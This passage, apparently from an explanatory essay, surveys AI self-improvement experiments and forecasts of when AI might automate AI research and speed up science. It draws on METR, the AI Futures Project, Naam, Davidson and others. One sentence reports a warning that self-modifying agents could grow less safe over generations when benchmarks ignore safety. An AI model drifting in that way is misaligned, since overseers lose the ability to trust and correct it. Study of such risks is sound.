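There is a mathematical reason to expect this. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) analyses systems with frozen weights and an editable scaffold, which is the software around the model. If such a system has a fixed ceiling, its total gains can't exceed the distance to that ceiling, so they have to shrink towards zero. New tools can raise the ceiling, such as a script an agent writes to test changes it couldn't test before. But if each new tool adds less than the last, progress still levels off.

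Scores on a benchmark cannot exceed 100%, so no experiment with a fixed benchmark can show endless improvement, however good the system is. A plateau may mean only that the test has stopped giving useful information. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) proposes a way around this for a system that retrains its model. When gains stay below a set level for several rounds, the system examines its failures in more detail, then moves on to harder problems and finally to related tasks.

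In *RSI-Env* (2026), a system first edited the software around its model, which raised its score on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, from 82% to 85%. The improved system then wrote 48 training examples and retrained the model on them, which raised the score to 88%. This shows that an updated system can improve itself again. But the example covers only two steps, and across the wider experiments, gains on the target test sometimes came with losses elsewhere.

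### Experiments, errors and narrow searches

Learning can help a system choose better experiments, but somebody still has to run them. Without new evidence, the system would mostly learn from its own guesses. Cunningham and Shetty point out that their model treats progress as depending only on thinking, while real AI research also needs scarce computing power for experiments.

Supporters can reply that an agent learning from its actions would choose more informative experiments and so need fewer. That would help less in medicine than in mathematics, because the remaining trials would still take years. Hughes and colleagues also think an open-ended system needs a source of evidence to test its ideas against. The disagreement is therefore about how much experimental work an agent can avoid by choosing experiments better.

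Errors are a problem even where experiments are easy to run. A system that learns something false can let it influence which experiments it runs next, and may then train on the misleading results. If each update had a 1% chance of adding a lasting error that tests missed, the chance of no such errors after 100 updates would be 37%. At Cursor's fastest pace, 100 updates would take about three weeks.

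In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, a version without an archive always built on its latest working agent, and a bad change made later improvements harder. With the archive, the system could go back to an earlier agent and try something else. But going back helps only if somebody notices the error. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out something important, such as safety, self-modification could make the agents worse in that respect over successive generations.

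A system that trains on its own successes may also stop exploring other approaches, and it can improve steadily for years while still having obvious gaps. AlphaZero, for example, learned Go purely by playing against itself, but researchers later beat re-creations of it with strategies simple enough for amateur players to learn. Hughes and colleagues write that novelty and learnability "give no guarantee of coverage".

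The usual response is to keep some unpromising ideas. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, every archived agent keeps some chance of selection, and two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents. A search that kept only improvements would have missed that route. Hughes and colleagues suggest that language models could also help identify interesting ideas, since they have learned what people find interesting. That would help filter out pointless novelty, but the models might undervalue a discovery unlike anything people have cared about before.

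Sharing lessons between copies could make the narrowing worse. Copies that learn from one another waste less time on known dead ends, but they may start to think alike and choose the same next experiment, bringing back the duplication that sharing was meant to remove. A lack of diverse ideas was already the clearest limit on the research agents in *Athanor*. A laboratory might do better to share failed attempts widely and let some copies develop their judgement separately.

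## Forecasts of the rate of progress

No self-improving system has run long enough to show whether it could keep improving, so forecasts of how fast discovery will advance rely on extrapolation. Some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, while others expect economic growth to stay close to normal for a decade or two. These forecasts could both be right, because the first is about AI systems and the second is about total economic output.

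### How fast AI itself improves

*Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), a small survey that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, contains one of the most carefully defined forecasts. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who have unusually accurate records on general questions. They estimated the chance that AI would make as much progress in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

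The survey measured progress in effective compute, which combines computing power with better methods. A model trained with twice the computing power, using methods that need half as much for the same result, counts as a fourfold gain. Because such gains multiply, tripling the pace of progress requires much more than tripling annual growth. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year for six years, making the same progress in two years would require it to grow a thousandfold a year.

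The experts gave this a median chance of 20%, and the superforecasters gave it 8%. When both groups assumed that AI systems had already beaten people at month-long, open-ended research projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' only to 20.5%, so such a result would remove most of the disagreement. But the sample was very small, and on several questions the answers differed by orders of magnitude.

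In November 2026, after an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, METR published something closer to a measurement than a forecast. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on scores from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. If the pace has exactly doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its old level.

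This is important evidence, but outsiders can't check much of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, and that METR considers a speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

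The doubled pace doesn't answer the survey's question either. It covers one company, and METR compared it with March 2024 to October 2025, not with the survey's baseline of 2018 to 2024. The survey's threefold pace would also have to last for two years. A single year at double speed could be a temporary burst, a lasting faster pace or the start of a self-sustaining acceleration. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

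### When AI might do all AI research

Other forecasters predict the date of a milestone instead of the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. The scenario's *Timelines Forecast* (April 2025) used two models to predict when AI would become a superhuman programmer. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, got medians of 2027 and 2028 from them, but his 80% ranges ran to 2039 in one model and past 2050 in the other.

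In December 2025 the AI Futures Project pushed back its median forecast for fully automated coding by three to five years. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes the change mainly to better modelling of how AI speeds up research, and to a lesser extent to new evidence. The project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, was now forecasting "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, and the revised model put superintelligence in 2034.

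METR's report on Anthropic reversed much of this. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes the group's November 2026 update, in which all its forecasters expect AI that can take over AI research to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Its dates have moved by years in both directions within twelve months, first because of a new model and then largely because of one report. Any single median from the group deserves less weight than the wide ranges it published in 2025.

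Mowshowitz puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. A September 2026 paper by Clark, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and others describes tentative extrapolations in which AI could do months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

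Forecasts of broader abilities give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel that includes highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff of leading AI companies and policy experts (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047. All these dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

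Much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from differing definitions of the milestone. The panel's AGI must outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, while the AI Futures Project's 2027 milestone covers only AI research. The AGI question also depends on whether most panellists will agree that AGI exists, which isn't quite the same as whether it does. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record that the institute had to correct its report of another question over the same distinction, because that question asked people to predict the panel's later judgement.

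Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, estimate about a 60% chance that once AI has taken over the research, better software would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They put the chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one at about 20%.

### The case that the loop is too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam expects rapid progress but no explosion. He calculates from current data that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

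His main evidence is OpenAI's record of how its models did on real research tasks. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 15 minutes long. At the same success rate, METR measured a length of about three hours for Claude Mythos Preview on coding tasks, and the *AI 2027* scenario had predicted about 11 hours by July. Anthropic's own figures also showed that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none entirely by itself.

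Naam acknowledges that OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's. A researcher may also step in because it is quicker, even when the model would eventually have succeeded alone. But a 44-fold difference between the scenario and OpenAI's data is too large to dismiss. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) adds data from Google and reports that the gap widened between June and October.

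METR's doubled pace doesn't refute this. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, which can save them a great deal of time even if they often have to correct it. A loop that runs without people needs AI that can reliably complete long chains of tasks. The METR report does weaken another of Naam's arguments, that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone still fit a steady trend with a single jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, and Naam couldn't have seen those.

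The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas raise a separate objection, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. They found that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last, and they conclude from an economic model of the loop that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Dwarkesh Patel argues, by contrast, that AI research resembles mathematics, where models that couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 have recently succeeded by applying enormous persistence to problems within reach. The comparison works best for research that a program can score quickly.

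### Science and the economy

The best-known forecast about science is in Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. He described powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. He settled on a tenfold speed-up, and was less sure about a hundredfold one, because experiments take time and some must be done in sequence.

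Later accounts often drop these conditions. Shimabukuro (2026), for example, describes the essay as arguing that AI could fit a century of scientific progress into a decade, although the forecast was about biology, not all of science. ETV Bharat reports that in September 2026 Amodei called on the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. A slowdown would delay the start of the 5 to 10 years in his forecast but would not change how much progress he expects in that period.

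MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a decade. They start from how fast AI's capacity for mental work is growing. *The Coming Intelligence Explosion*, a blog post that draws on their paper, estimates that this capacity is growing hundreds of times faster than that of humans. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort could grow almost as fast as AI's.

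According to Bloom and colleagues, the United States has had to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing steadily. At that rate, a century of progress takes nearly eight doublings, or about a 200-fold increase in effort. To get the same progress in a decade, effort would have to double about every 16 months. The amount of AI thinking could plausibly grow that fast, so the forecast could hold even if research keeps getting harder at its usual rate.

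The other parts of research effort would be harder to increase. Laboratories, trials and machines would also have to multiply, or AI would have to find ways to do research with far fewer of them. Even data centres may grow more slowly than that. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the median expert expects the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. That is growth of about 17% a year, although better chips would increase computing power further.

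Forecasts of economic growth depend even more on the slow steps. Charles Jones thinks the effect of AI will be modest for a decade or two, and he expects the weak links to take a long time to automate. In the simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, growth becomes infinite within six years of the point when AI does all software research. Because the six years start only at that point, the two forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest.

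The experts and superforecasters in the METR survey agreed on much about AI but disagreed about its effects. They estimated the chances of four extreme events, including a doubling or a halving of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed that AI progress had accelerated tenfold. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean AGI, which they expected to transform energy use. The superforecasters thought physical barriers and human decisions would prevent such changes.

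The main forecasts, grouped by what they predict:

| Forecaster | Date | Quantity | Number | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR survey | Aug 2025 | Threefold faster AI progress for two years | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) | Before 2029 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Aug 2025 | Over 3 years of AI progress in under one | About 60% | AI already does all AI research |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI research without people | At least 60% | By the end of 2028 |
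| Forecasting Research Institute | June 2026 | AGI | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | It arrives before 2100 |
| Hinton, Bengio and others | Sept 2026 | AI does months-long research projects | Mid-2028 | Tentative extrapolations hold |
| Naam | Sept 2026 | Strength of the self-improvement loop | 5–10 times too weak | Current data |
| AI Futures Project | Nov 2026 | AI able to take over AI research | Likely in 2027 | No deliberate slowdown |
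| Amodei | Oct 2024 | Biology and medicine | 50–100 years of progress in 5–10 | Powerful AI exists |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 2025 | Technology in general | A century of progress in a decade | AI research effort keeps growing fast |
| Charles Jones | 2026 | Economic growth | Modest effect for a decade or two | Weak links take long to automate |

### Which assumption makes the difference

Davidson and Houlden disagree with Naam about the same loop, so their numbers can be compared to find where they differ. Davidson and Houlden's result depends on three uncertain quantities: how much faster software improves once AI does all the research, the return to research, and how far software can improve.

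A rough calculation shows how much the first two matter. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency doubles every six months. If growth in computing power has contributed equally, AI has been gaining the equivalent of four doublings a year, or twelve in three years. With a fixed number of chips, software has to supply all twelve. The table shows how many months this takes, assuming that researchers don't duplicate one another's work and that software is still far from its limits.

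| Software progress at first | Return of 0.8 | Return of 1 | Return of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster than now | 111 months | 36 months | 21 months |
| 4 times faster | 55 months | 18 months | 10 months |
| 8 times faster | 28 months | 9 months | 5 months |

The twelve doublings fit within a year in three of the nine combinations. All the returns in the table are within or close to the range of published estimates, so plausible inputs to the same model can give very different answers. If computing power is a bottleneck, Ho and Whitfill's highest estimate of the return falls to 0.63. At that return, the twelve doublings would take about 16 years, even starting from an eightfold speed-up.

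Training also takes time, which Eth and Davidson count as one of two major obstacles, though they think developers could make training runs progressively shorter. If each run takes three months, only four generations of models fit in a year, and each would have to bring three doublings. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord argues that forecasters have neglected how long each cycle of AI improving AI takes, and that runaway growth is harder to reach than recent forecasting models imply.

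Naam's number, in contrast, describes the loop as it works now. The growth condition requires a product above 1, so a loop that must become 5 to 10 times stronger has a product of 0.1 to 0.2. A figure that low doesn't require pessimism about rising difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation gives about 0.2 with a return of 1, if the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported applies only to people's work and people account for a third of research spending.

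Full automation would raise that 0.2 to 1, a fivefold increase, while raising the return from 1 to 1.2 would add only another 20%. On these figures, most of the gap comes from the assumption that AI takes over all of the research, and little from how quickly research gets harder.

If AI did take over the research, the dispute would shift to whether the return to research is above 1 and whether limited computing power holds it down. Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but doubts that this would lead to runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough.

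Learning after release is mostly implicit in the forecasts' assumption of full automation. Eth and Davidson define the AI systems in their forecast as able to replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Such a worker learns on the job, so Eth and Davidson assume that AI can do something equivalent, but they don't specify how. Naam explicitly lists the difficulty of learning reliably from ongoing experience among the reasons why superhuman ability in mathematics doesn't imply superhuman judgement elsewhere.

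In Mowshowitz's summary, the AI Futures Project's forecasters instead treat "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, as the main limit. People acquire much of their taste from experience, but a frozen model might acquire it in training, as models have acquired much of their mathematical skill. In 2025 Patel called the lack of continual learning a huge problem, yet his comparison with mathematics relies on results for which no model is known to have needed continual learning.

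### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasters have often underestimated progress on benchmarks, and the Forecasting Research Institute has concluded that its own median expert does so substantially. Clark lists the length of task, in human working time, that the best models could complete with 50% reliability: about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026.

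The panel's forecast for longer tasks may also prove too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Three months later, Naam estimated a task length of about 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The estimate is an extrapolation from Epoch AI's rule of thumb that every five ECI points double the task length, not a test result. If it is right, all three groups were too slow, and the superforecasters, usually the more cautious group, came closest.

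Forecasts about AI's effect on AI research have also been too low. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, while METR's range for the whole acceleration starts at 1.3. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance that benchmark trends would accelerate as much as they did. He also made the opposite error. In December 2025, he wrote that events were running somewhat behind *AI 2027*, but by the following November, his group calculated that METR's estimate put the acceleration five months ahead of it.

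This does not show that forecasts of scientific discovery are also too low. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and answers that are possible to score, and a model can attempt thousands in a day. Naam calls this a selection effect, because tasks that are easy to score tend to be tidier. OpenAI's internal data suggest that the effect is large even in computer science, where experiments are comparatively quick. It is probably larger in fields with slow experiments, such as medicine.

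The forecasts of much faster science can't be checked yet. Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin only when somebody builds the AI he described, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's decade has barely started, if at all. A forecaster who has been wrong about every benchmark since 2022 could still prove right about the pace of biology.
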